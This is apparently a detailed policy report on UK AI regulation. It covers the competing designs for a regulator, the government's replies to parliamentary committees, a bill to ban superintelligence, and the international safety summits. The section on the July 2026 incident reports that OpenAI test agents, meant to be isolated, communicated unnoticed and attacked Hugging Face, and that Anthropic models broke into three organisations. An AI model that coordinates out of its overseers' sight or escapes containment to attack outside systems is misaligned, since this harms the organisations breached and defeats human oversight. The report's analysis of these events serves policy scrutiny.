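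Independence from government matters because the government buys AI. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* puts the number of public sector AI contracts at about 1,500, worth a reported £3.35 billion, and notes that ministers hope AI will save between £45 billion and £87 billion a year. A department counting on its share of those savings is badly placed to decide whether to switch the software off. People can challenge a system in court, but the group argues that a judgment against one system does not deal with wider faults in the technology.

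Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the June debate that one regulator could not possibly cover business, health, education, defence and the media. Supporters of a single regulator can reply that it would set common rules and leave the details to people who know each field. This is a reasonable answer, but the more a central body delegates, the more it resembles Holmes's coordinator rather than the JCHR's regulator.

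### A regulator for frontier developers only

Supporters of a narrower regulator focus on the development of AI, where they think the danger arises. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, told the June debate that recent models had exposed serious risks that originate in development. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because of what it could do, but he thought a more "blindly profit-driven company" might not. Baroness Alexander, also Labour, compared AI with nuclear technology, which also has both civilian and military uses. But governments knew what they were regulating with nuclear technology because they had developed it in their own laboratories. With AI, a government without legal powers learns only what the private companies developing it choose to disclose.

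A regulator for these companies would have few organisations to supervise and could hire for one kind of expertise. Almost all small firms would fall outside its remit. It would not help Holmes's job applicants unless the fault came from a frontier model, so its supporters still need to explain how other AI should be regulated.

Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, objected that companies already have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously, citing Anthropic's decision to let AISI evaluate Mythos. The example supported his argument in June, but in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. It now counts against him, because it shows that a company with a commercial incentive may cooperate on one model and not on its successor.

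### Existing regulators with more money

Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered the June debate, defended the sectoral approach, saying that regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own fields. The government therefore thinks most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. In January 2026 it wrote to 19 regulators asking how they would enable safe innovation with AI. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, would go a little further, with a short law requiring existing regulators to apply a set of principles. He wanted to avoid years of argument like those over the Online Safety Act.

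Three of these regulators gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026, and they were in very different positions. Ofcom's witness, Andrew Breeze, said it had about 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but did not make clear whether the first figure included the second. He said Ofcom had the resources to meet the challenge. The budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) had been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, called this a 35% cut over ten years. The government had promised to talk to regulators about their future needs before its spending review, but she said nobody had done so with the EHRC.

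William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was mostly content with the ICO's powers. New legislation would let it compel witnesses and make a company pay for a technical report on its own system. These powers would help the ICO investigate bias, because an outside expert could look at how a company built and tested a model.

Baroness Chakrabarti then asked whether any of the three regulators could refuse approval for a new AI product, and none could. Companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but Malcolm said it had "no veto as such". Breeze said that Ofcom had no powers over the "upstream layer", where developers build models, and relied on its relationship with AISI to learn about it. More money would let the EHRC take on more discrimination cases but would not give any of these regulators authority over a model in training.

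Computer Weekly reported that the regulators preferred a coordinating body to a single "super-regulator", but in the transcript Breeze and Stephenson both called this a live debate, and Malcolm gave no view. Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators first. Breeze said Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise.

Regulators already coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where Ofcom, the ICO and the competition and financial regulators share knowledge and run joint projects. The EHRC, which deals with discrimination by AI, is not a member. Breeze said that four members was about right, partly because a larger group is harder to coordinate. At least 13 regulators are responsible for some part of AI, so this difficulty is an argument for a coordinator with its own staff and some authority.

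Finance is a good test of the sectoral approach because financial regulators have more money and stronger powers than most. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that more than three-quarters of financial firms were using AI. It thought that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what happened. It wanted the regulators to run stress tests for a market shock caused by AI, and the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer protection rules apply to AI. A legal regime already allowed the authorities to supervise technology companies that banks depend on, including AI and cloud providers, but the Treasury had not designated any companies under it more than a year after it began.

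The committee's findings weaken the claim that existing regulators lack only money. Financial authorities had the means to do more but were slow to use them. A new AI regulator could be just as slow, though it would find it harder to treat AI as another body's responsibility.

### Putting AISI into law

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and engineer, told the June debate that after an election, a government hostile to AI regulation could repurpose or close AISI overnight. He had drafted a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body, but the bill did not come up in the ballot for parliamentary time. Since the break-up of the science department, AISI has answered to the Cabinet Office. The change has not obviously harmed AISI, but it shows how easily ministers can move the institute.

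Tarassenko's AISI would test advanced systems before and after deployment and advise the government and Parliament, but he did not propose that it should give orders to developers. Ministers would regulate on its advice, if necessary using "Henry VIII powers", which let them change an Act of Parliament by regulation. That would be quick, but many peers dislike such powers because Parliament has little chance to amend the resulting regulations. In the same debate, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones warned that another planned government bill could become a "Henry VIII power grab". Tarassenko has since proposed amendments on AISI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Mondaq.

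A stronger version would give AISI the right to demand access to models and stop a release. The main attraction is that AISI already has the staff. By June it had tested more than 30 models, and Lloyd said Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of what it found. A new regulator might need years to reach that standard.

### Banning superintelligence

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill introduced in September 2026, would make it a crime to develop superintelligent AI. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, drafted it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government did not think it was the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch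 Up*, the bill was due for its second reading on 13 November and was unlikely to get much further.

According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". In the version published as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, these authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

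By the time a system clearly met that definition, it would be too late to prosecute anybody. The draft therefore also restricts the steps that might lead there:

- Large suppliers of computing power would record who their customers are and report to the Home Secretary.
- Developers would have to take precautions against making models better at cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, acquiring money by themselves or developing dangerous technology.
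- Anyone who set out to let AI systems carry out AI research largely by themselves would commit an offence.

The maximum sentence for that last offence is life imprisonment, the same as for developing a superintelligence. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. This part of the draft would probably have the most immediate effect, because it covers the self-improving AI that Burnham described to the Liaison Committee as a tipping point. 10 Downing Street wants countries to agree that humans must stay in control of such systems, whereas the draft would make working on them in Britain a crime punishable by imprisonment.

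Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. If he is right, a regulator that required developers to prove such systems safe would have to refuse every application. Under a ban, companies would at least know this before they spent money on development.

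One objection is that some of the restricted skills are useful. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps people repair them as well as exploit them. The draft partly meets this objection by requiring the Home Secretary to show Parliament that the precautions restrict no more than the risk requires. The definition is a bigger problem. A model that helps a gang evade the police arguably already helps it circumvent a human authority, and a court would have to decide when that amounted to serious damage to national security. A researcher could therefore face a life sentence for work that they might not know in advance was covered.

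The draft gives powers to the Home Secretary rather than creating a regulator. The Home Secretary could order inspections, suspend work and give a company an emergency direction even if it had broken no rule. Each direction would last up to six months and could be renewed. The Home Secretary could also hand these powers to another public body, so Parliament could in principle combine the ban with any of the other designs.

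### What each design could have done in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyber-attacks. OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart from one another. They communicated for several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Mondaq. OpenAI's incident report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

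The table assumes that each design was already law and that OpenAI was within its reach.

| Design | Who would have known, and when | What they could have ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator for all AI | The regulator, from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July or OpenAI's report after 20 July | With the JCHR's powers, an investigation, sanctions and the withdrawal of any model already on sale. Holmes's Authority could have coordinated other regulators |
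| Frontier regulator | The regulator, before the test if developers had to give notice of dangerous tests; otherwise after 20 July | Better containment before the test; a pause in testing afterwards |
| Existing regulators | The ICO, soon after Hugging Face found the break-in, if it exposed personal data from the UK | Better protection of the data, and possibly a fine, but nothing about the test |
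| AISI as a statutory adviser | AISI might have known beforehand how capable the models were, but would have learned of the attack from others | Nothing itself; ministers could have acted on its advice if they had the powers |
| Superintelligence ban | The Home Secretary, before the test if inspectors had checked the models' hacking skills; otherwise from 16 July | Suspension of the tests, or an emergency direction to change them |

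Most of the powers in the right-hand column would have come too late. OpenAI could not have reported on 11 July what it did not discover until 20 July, and nobody could have ordered a stop without knowing there was something to stop. A rule requiring OpenAI to isolate the agents properly during the test and monitor what they did might have prevented the attack. A frontier regulator, or a Home Secretary acting under the Superintelligence Bill, could make such a rule. The other designs would need extra powers to do so.

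Early reports would still have had some value. OpenAI's disclosure of its accident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it discovered that its models had broken into three organisations. Mondaq attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company helping it with the tests, which had left the models with internet access. A regulator that received reports in confidence could pass on such warnings without waiting for a company to decide what to publish.

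The assumption that OpenAI was within reach is doubtful, because the Superintelligence Bill creates offences only for activity with a substantial part in the UK. It would not cover a test that an American company ran in America. Before the incident, Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency and would require data centres to install the equipment to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The same limit applies to this amendment, so it would help against a dangerous system running in the UK but not against one attacking the UK from abroad. Sobel acknowledged in PoliticsHome that the power was "not without its limits".

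### Whether harm comes from the model or its use

Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines at the JCHR's February hearing. She said that drug companies do a great deal of good but could also do a great deal of harm, and that nobody would want to be without a medicines regulator. Breeze replied that the right approach depends on what AI is compared with. If AI is more like electricity, Breeze said, the government should leave most regulation to the regulators of the sectors that AI affects most.

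Neither medicines nor electricity is a very good comparison for AI. A medicines regulator can test whether a drug treats a particular disease at a particular dose, but a general-purpose model has no particular purpose to test. The comparison with electricity omits the risk that a model can break into other companies' computers during a test.

Face recognition shows how the two sources of harm can occur together. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the algorithm used with the police national database had produced false matches for black women at rates of up to 9.9%, which a test before release could have found. She also said that police in London had used live face recognition more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. That was a decision by the police, and a perfectly accurate algorithm would not have changed it. Similarly, when HMRC used AI to find parents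 who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country, 63% of the people it identified had not left permanently. Some had come home through Ireland, so the travel records were incomplete. Someone who understood the benefit system would have been more likely to spot this than someone who understood the model.

The evidence therefore supports checks in both places, but it does not show that one organisation has to do both. Testing a frontier model for cyber-attacks takes very different skills from understanding child benefit.

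### Whether a tester can also enforce

The BIST Committee wants to keep testing and enforcement apart so that developers remain open with AISI. The ICO's experience suggests that one body can manage both. For five years it has run a "sandbox", where it advises companies that are developing products, and it can also fine companies that misuse personal data. Malcolm said that working with engineers early was among the most effective things the ICO does.

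The comparison is imperfect because companies know that the ICO can investigate them whether or not they join the sandbox. AISI has no such power, so a developer that dislikes its questions can stop answering. A legal right of access would reduce that problem even if another body enforced it. The right of access therefore matters more than which body enforces it, and it is the part of the case for a stronger AISI that creating a separate regulator would weaken least.

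### Capture and scarce expertise

A regulator for frontier AI alone would be the easiest for industry to capture, because it would deal with a handful of very rich companies, recruit from them and lose staff to them. A regulator for all AI would also hear from banks, hospitals, unions and campaigners, which would make it harder for one industry to dominate. Existing regulators would be harder to capture too, because a company would have to win over several of them. But the Open Rights Group is equally worried about lobbying of the government itself, which could affect AISI because it is part of the government.

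Independence from ministers would help with lobbying of that kind but would not stop a regulator from relying on industry's experts. To avoid that, the regulator would need enough money to hire its own experts, rules on staff moving to companies they have supervised, and a regular practice of publishing the reasons for its decisions.

Few people can test a frontier model properly, so it would be wasteful for 13 regulators to compete for them. But regulators also need people who know how a hospital or a court works, and moving those people to a central AI body would take them away from the places they understand. It seems better to keep the model testers in one organisation and share their findings with the regulators. AISI already does a little of this through its work with Ofcom.

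### Small firms and foreign developers

Lord Young thought more red tape would favour large companies with compliance departments and penalise "scrappy upstarts". This objection is strongest against a regulator that covers all AI and requires approval for many products, and hardly applies to one that supervises only frontier developers. Relying on existing regulators also burdens small firms. Malcolm said businesses sometimes complain that they want answers from every regulator at once, which a scheme run by one regulator cannot give them. A start-up selling a health app may have to deal with the ICO over its data and the medicines regulator over its diagnoses, and a body that coordinated the two well could save it money.

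Regulating foreign companies would be difficult whichever body had the powers. Ofcom's experience is partly encouraging. Breeze said that big technology companies are easier to deal with because they have staff, investments and customers in Britain, while small, risky services abroad have little to lose. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to services that ignore it, but it had not yet tested that power. Most frontier developers are big companies with similar ties to Britain, so a British regulator would have some influence over what they sell there.

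It would have much less influence over what they test at home. Young wanted Britain to negotiate common rules with the United States and build them into trade agreements, based on American free speech principles rather than the EU's approach. The Superintelligence Bill would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to hold at least one ministerial meeting on it every six months. The two proposals would differ on almost everything such an agreement should contain, but both are based on the view that a British regulator cannot supervise a laboratory in California by itself.

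## How has the UK government answered these recommendations?

Conservative and Labour governments have both accepted in writing that developers of the most powerful AI will probably need binding rules, but neither has introduced a bill to impose them. Ministers have taken narrower powers over illegal content and chatbots, and otherwise rely on developers letting AISI test their models. The government missed the November 2026 deadline for replying to the JCHR, and its reply to the BIST Committee is not due until January 2027.

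### From refusal to promise

The Conservative government set out its position on 6 February 2024 in its response to the consultation on its AI white paper. Computer Weekly's *Government reaffirms commitment to hold off on AI laws* reports that ministers would not legislate until they had to, and would leave AI to existing regulators in the meantime. In the same response, ministers offered some "initial thinking" about binding requirements for a few developers, because voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems. They therefore expected their approach to be inadequate for frontier AI, but did not say when they would replace it.

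The Confederation of British Industry, an employers' group, praised the government for resisting "the temptation to rush to legislate". But Paul Nowak, general secretary of the Trades Union Congress, wanted a law on AI at work and accused ministers of "ducking this issue".

In April ministers replied to the Lords committee that had called for compulsory tests of the riskiest models. In its *Government Response* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology agreed that large language models would bring change comparable to the invention of the internet, and cited this as the reason for its "pro-innovation" approach. Edgar reports in *Action Needed Around Copyright and Competition in AI, Open Letter Says* that the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, commended the government's progress but wrote back with serious reservations about its handling of copyright and its wider strategy.

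Labour won the election that July with a manifesto pledge to regulate the same few developers, and repeated the commitment in its first King's Speech. It also inherited SITC's final report and answered it in January 2025, more than seven months after publication. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the government agreed that AI-specific legislation was required and said it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. It also said it would put AISI on a statutory footing.

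This reply went further than SITC's recommendation, which only asked ministers to stand ready to legislate. But the Society for Computers and Law does not mention any commitment to the published triggers or quarterly reviews that SITC also wanted.

### How the promise faded

No consultation had appeared by 29 October 2025, when a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights of rumours that ministers had put it off until the new year. The witness also said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a bill would have done little about the hiring and benefits software that worried the committee, since organisations were already using it.

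Ministers had meanwhile begun to emphasise a different policy. In July 2025 an MP asked what assessment the government had made of the merits of an independent AI regulator. Feryal Clark, then a minister in the science department, replied that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", and that existing regulators were best placed to do it. Her reply, republished on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), did not mention any assessment.

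The word "most" left room for a separate law on frontier models. But in 2026, ministers gave the same answer when MPs asked about the most dangerous systems. In April, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI was gathering evidence about the risks. His first point did not answer the question, because an AI system that can mount a serious cyber-attack is outside that majority.

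In a similar exchange in the Commons on 20 May, an MP cited warnings that advanced AI could pose risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats, and asked what would replace voluntary commitments. The minister pointed to rules that apply at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots, according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief.

Narayan had by then also backed away from the promise to put AISI into law. In February 2026 he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), where Chi Onwurah, the chair of SITC, was a guest questioner (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Onwurah asked whether there was a plan to give AISI a statutory footing. Narayan replied that AISI's access to models was unparalleled and that he had "seen no reason" to reform its design, though he would keep the question under review.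 He did not explain why the government's position had changed since it told Onwurah's committee, thirteen months earlier, that it would put AISI on a statutory footing.

Earlier in the hearing, Onwurah had asked about gaps in regulation. SITC had called for an analysis of these gaps in 2023, and the science secretary, Liz Kendall, had since promised legislation to close any that came to light. Narayan said he had not seen "a single look" at where the gaps on AI were. His department had found one, in online safety, and had acted on it. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had searched for others, but offered to ask them. Kendall's promise would achieve much less if nobody was looking for gaps across the whole of government.

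### Access without a law

Ministers defended AISI's voluntary arrangements by pointing to its results. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords on 16 June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, before their release.

Narayan used this to argue against legislating when he appeared before the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over models before release. Narayan said that the outcome mattered more than the legal mechanism and that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had access to unreleased models because of a statute. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to the closed frontier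 models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had achieved this by building an institute the companies wanted to work with. He argued that anyone proposing a different mechanism should therefore show that it would do better. He said he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing at some point.

Maynard doubted that the outcome was as good as Narayan claimed. He said AISI could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time for testing. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail.

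Narayan argued, in part, that none of the companies was British. This was an overstatement, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but he was right that Britain has little hold over the other two. He called Britain's access "very tenuous". That is a reason to be careful about annoying the companies, as he implied, but also a reason to want a legal right of access that would survive if the companies or the US government changed their minds. A law could meet both concerns by giving AISI a right of access for use only when cooperation failed.

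OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face three days after the hearing. Then, in September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it, so the voluntary system was no longer producing the result Narayan had asked MPs to judge it by. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the case in the Commons with Andy Burnham, who was by then prime minister. Burnham acknowledged AI's "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. When Liam Byrne asked about legislation that month, Narayan said only that every option was under consideration.

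Byrne had also struggled to arrange a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to its director on 7 September that the committee had asked to meet the institute in July and received no confirmation until that week. The date offered fell in the party conference recess, when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote. The director gave evidence in October, three months after the committee had asked to hear from the body at the centre of the government's policy.

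### The powers ministers took instead

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 is the nearest the government has come to a law on AI safety. According to Rough, section 248 gives ministers a new power to make regulations. Narayan explains the problem ministers had in mind in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share material with one another, search services and pornography sites. A chatbot that neither connects its users nor searches the live internet can fall outside all these categories. If such a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm, the 2023 Act might not apply, although it would apply to the same words posted on a social network.

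Narayan thought the Act already dealt with most of the risk from chatbots, and described the rest as a "theoretical possibility". He said the government had moved quickly after he and Kendall met bereaved families, whose experiences concerned online harm in general rather than chatbots.

A power to make regulations lets ministers respond faster than a new Act would, but it protects nobody until they use it, and they had not done so by October. It also addresses what a chatbot tells its users, which is a very different problem from an agent breaking out of a company's test environment.

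The government has been willing to put a duty on developers in one case. Narayan told the JCHR that the government had made clear that model developers face distinct criminal liability over a system's ability to create child sexual abuse material. Ministers therefore accept that the law can hold a model's developer liable, as well as its user, when they can define the harm precisely. The BIST Committee's first request, for legal definitions of unacceptable harm, would apply the same approach to frontier risks.

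The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill focuses on protecting potential victims. It would update the security duties of organisations that run essential services, and extend them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. This could make it harder for an AI agent to break into a hospital network, but the bill would not require the agent's developer to contain it. MPs and peers proposed amendments on AISI and emergency shutdowns to fill some of the bill's gaps.

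Another government bill, the Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill, is meant to loosen rules. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told the Business and Trade Committee in July that it would let regulators create "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products under adapted rules. He expected AI to feature "pretty heavily", and gave clinical trials and autonomous vessels as examples. The government has found parliamentary time for a bill that would help companies use AI, but its bill on the most powerful AI developers has yet to appear.

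After the summer's incidents, which the Commons discussed on 7 September, the government also announced an "agentic AI incident response capability". Rough quotes a comparison of this capability to first responders for cyber-attacks. Such a team could limit the damage from an escaped agent once somebody reported it, but the announcement did not require developers to report incidents.

### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

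The government was describing the risks in much stronger terms by the time Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November. In February, Narayan had told the JCHR that international discussion was moving away from "super long-term risk" towards problems people experience now, which he called "a very helpful shift". In July, he told MPs that the risks from frontier models were the most important set of risks facing the country.

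Burnham read out passages from AISI's letter. The institute told him that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up. It did not know how far the process would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without people. Burnham himself said this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV.

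He also gave the committee evidence of harm that had already happened. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC. During the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, officials took some services offline as a precaution. Payments continued, and Burnham said there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. Investigators had inferred from the speed and nature of the activity that the attackers used AI, but had not yet established who was responsible.

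The main domestic announcement was a new Cabinet committee, a group of senior ministers who settle policy that crosses departments, to oversee the government's work on AI. AISI is in the Cabinet Office and other AI policy is in the business department, so the committee has plenty to settle. It may also help to get a bill drafted, because disagreements between departments have to be resolved first. But it has no authority over developers. Burnham admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to have an AI minister in the Cabinet, and said he was now extremely relieved to have appointed one.

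Neither LBC nor WSOC-TV reports any commitment to a British bill. Burnham hoped to secure his guardrails through an agreement at the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The BIST Committee had told ministers twelve days earlier that work on a treaty must not delay safeguards at home. A G20 agreement needs the support of the United States, whose president wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

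Until there is a law or a treaty, the prime minister has to persuade the companies. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday before the hearing and pressed both about the pace of progress. On the day of the hearing, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Whether or not the call influenced that decision, Anthropic chose how long the delay would be.

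### Replies overdue and replies pending

The government did not respond by the JCHR's deadline of 14 November, and the committee can do little except ask again. Privacy International, which had given evidence to the inquiry, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed "with no commitments". It joined other organisations in writing to Burnham and Narayan to complain of a "continued failure" to regulate AI on the basis of human rights.

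The table sets out the main recommendations since 2023 and what became of them.

| Recommendation | Government's answer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SITC, August 2023: a short AI Bill giving regulators a duty of "due regard" to AI principles | No such bill in the King's Speech of November 2023; ministers declined in February 2024 to legislate early | No general AI law |
| SITC, 2023: an analysis of gaps in AI regulation | Kendall promised SITC legislation to close any gaps | No overall analysis known to the AI minister in February 2026; new powers over chatbots, unused by October |
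| Lords Communications and Digital Committee, February 2024: compulsory safety tests for high-risk models | A defence of the "pro-innovation" approach, in April 2024 | AISI still needs developers' agreement to test |
| SITC, May 2024: stand ready to legislate | Agreement in January 2025 that a law was needed, with a consultation "shortly" and AISI on a statutory footing | No government bill; AISI not in statute |
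| JCHR, September 2026: an AI Bill, a single regulator and a legal basis for AISI | None by the deadline of 14 November | No government bill |
| JCHR, September 2026: give effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI | None by the deadline; Narayan had said in February that he saw no significant obstacles | Signed but not ratified |
| BIST Committee, November 2026: an AI Safety and Security Bill and a separate frontier regulator | Due by 18 January 2027 | No government bill; a new Cabinet committee |

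Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ratifying the Council of Europe's convention would take extensive work. The government had not decided how far to apply the convention to private companies, and ratifying it without covering them would leave out most AI developers.

The BIST Committee may get a more informative reply than the JCHR has, because it scrutinises the department that now handles AI policy and plans to keep its inquiry open. It asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session, so even if the government accepted every recommendation, there would be no law for some time.

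### Why ministers have waited

Michelle Donelan, the Conservative technology secretary, told the Lords in February 2024 that "lurching towards legislation" could "bind our hands" and that the government could not "rush and get this wrong", according to Computer Weekly. Caution was easy to defend then, when the most capable chatbots were about a year old and AISI only a few months old. Almost three years later, it is much harder to describe a bill as rushed. Lord Holmes told the Lords in June 2026 that he doubted whether "wait and see" was ever the best approach to anything (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Alex Sobel, the JCHR's chair, accused ministers of lacking urgency, according to TRT Haber. His committee's proposed Act would leave the detail to codes of practice, which would restrict ministers less than Donelan feared.

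Labour ministers have relied more on the argument that existing law already covers AI. At the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Narayan was asked why AI, unlike medicines, needed no approval before sale. He said AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet", and that regulators could enforce the law after release while AISI would help companies reduce the risks beforehand. The comparison is awkward for him because SITC had used social media as its main example of governments acting too late.

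When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system in advance, Narayan's best example was the set of conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. She later pointed out that the same Act had removed most of the earlier restrictions on such decisions. He replied that people kept their rights to know about an automated decision, contest it and have a person intervene. Those rights help people after a machine has made a decision, so they do not give a regulator power to keep a system off the market.

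Ministers also worry about growth. Donelan said one of the biggest risks was that people would become "too scared to adopt" AI, and that safety and innovation were "two sides of the same coin". The BIST Committee starts from almost the same premise but concludes that businesses need a regulator before they will trust the technology. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks ministers have concentrated on the economic benefits, though it credits them with taking important steps against some risks, especially those to national security.

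Maynard told Narayan in July that Britain could not stop dangerous American models from going on sale. Narayan agreed, and his strongest argument was that it could not stop capable Chinese models that anyone can download either. Because Britain could not contain the technology completely, he thought it should concentrate on becoming more resilient, for instance by protecting its infrastructure. Some of this work is necessary whatever Parliament does, because nobody can recall the Chinese models.

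That is not a reason for Britain to leave the other models alone. Maynard had just read Narayan a line from *AI Scenarios 2030*, a report that the minister's department helped to write, which warned that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Narayan called that scenario improbable but said he took it seriously. If ministers think advanced models could do great harm, early access to the American ones is valuable because AISI can test them and warn hospitals and banks what to prepare for. The resilience Narayan wants depends partly on these tests, and companies are free to refuse them.

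## What have committees asked of international AI summits and treaties?

At an international summit in November 2023, leading AI developers agreed to work with governments on testing their new models before release. No law or treaty required this, and parliamentary committees have since asked for firmer measures. SITC wanted ministers to name any developer that refused to cooperate. The JCHR wants the UK to prepare to ratify a convention on AI and human rights. The BIST Committee wants a published plan for 2027, when the UK will chair the G20 group of large economies, and an assessment of the options for a new treaty.

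### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

Rishi Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about frontier AI and its risks. The signatories included the United States and China. The declaration created no legal obligations.

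The countries also agreed to produce a scientific report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and modelled on the UN's climate reports. This has probably been the summit's most durable result. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* says that 100 experts, put forward by 30 countries, contributed to the January 2025 edition. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence but does not require them to act on it.

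At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies developing AI made eight commitments, also voluntary, on the "severe risks" of the most advanced AI. They said they would assess and manage those risks, be accountable for doing so, and be suitably open with outsiders, including governments.

The series then moved away from safety. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the UK and the United States declined to sign its pledge on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and that Prime Minister Keir Starmer did not attend. India hosted the next summit in Delhi in February 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a parliamentary committee on his return that the central question there had been how to combine adoption and innovation with trust, security and safety.

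No summit in the series has produced a treaty. In 2023, an MP on SITC asked whether the Korean and French summits would still be about safety. The MP was told that the hosts would decide, although both had agreed to host on the understanding that safety would be the subject.

### What the developers promised

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (SITC) questioned Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative at the Bletchley summit, on 8 November 2023, six days after the summit ended. Clifford said that nine developers had agreed to work with governments to test their next generation of models before release for the most extreme risks, such as help with a biological attack (SITC, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

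Seven of the nine companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other two were the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. The government participants were the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore.

Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the developers had agreed to give full access to their models. Clifford said they would give the access needed for testing. The UK was not asking for the weights, because it needed to test a model in the form that the public would use. If a company planned to let anyone download a model, the tests would have to cover the full model. He added that the developers' agreement was not a law and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

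The published wording is softer than Clifford's account. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session, opens by saying that participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together. A UK Government press release says they agreed that governments have "a role in seeing that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs". This matters because it means companies are no longer the only judges of their own models. But it does not entitle any one government to see a particular model. A developer that had shown its model only to American officials could argue that it had kept the agreement.

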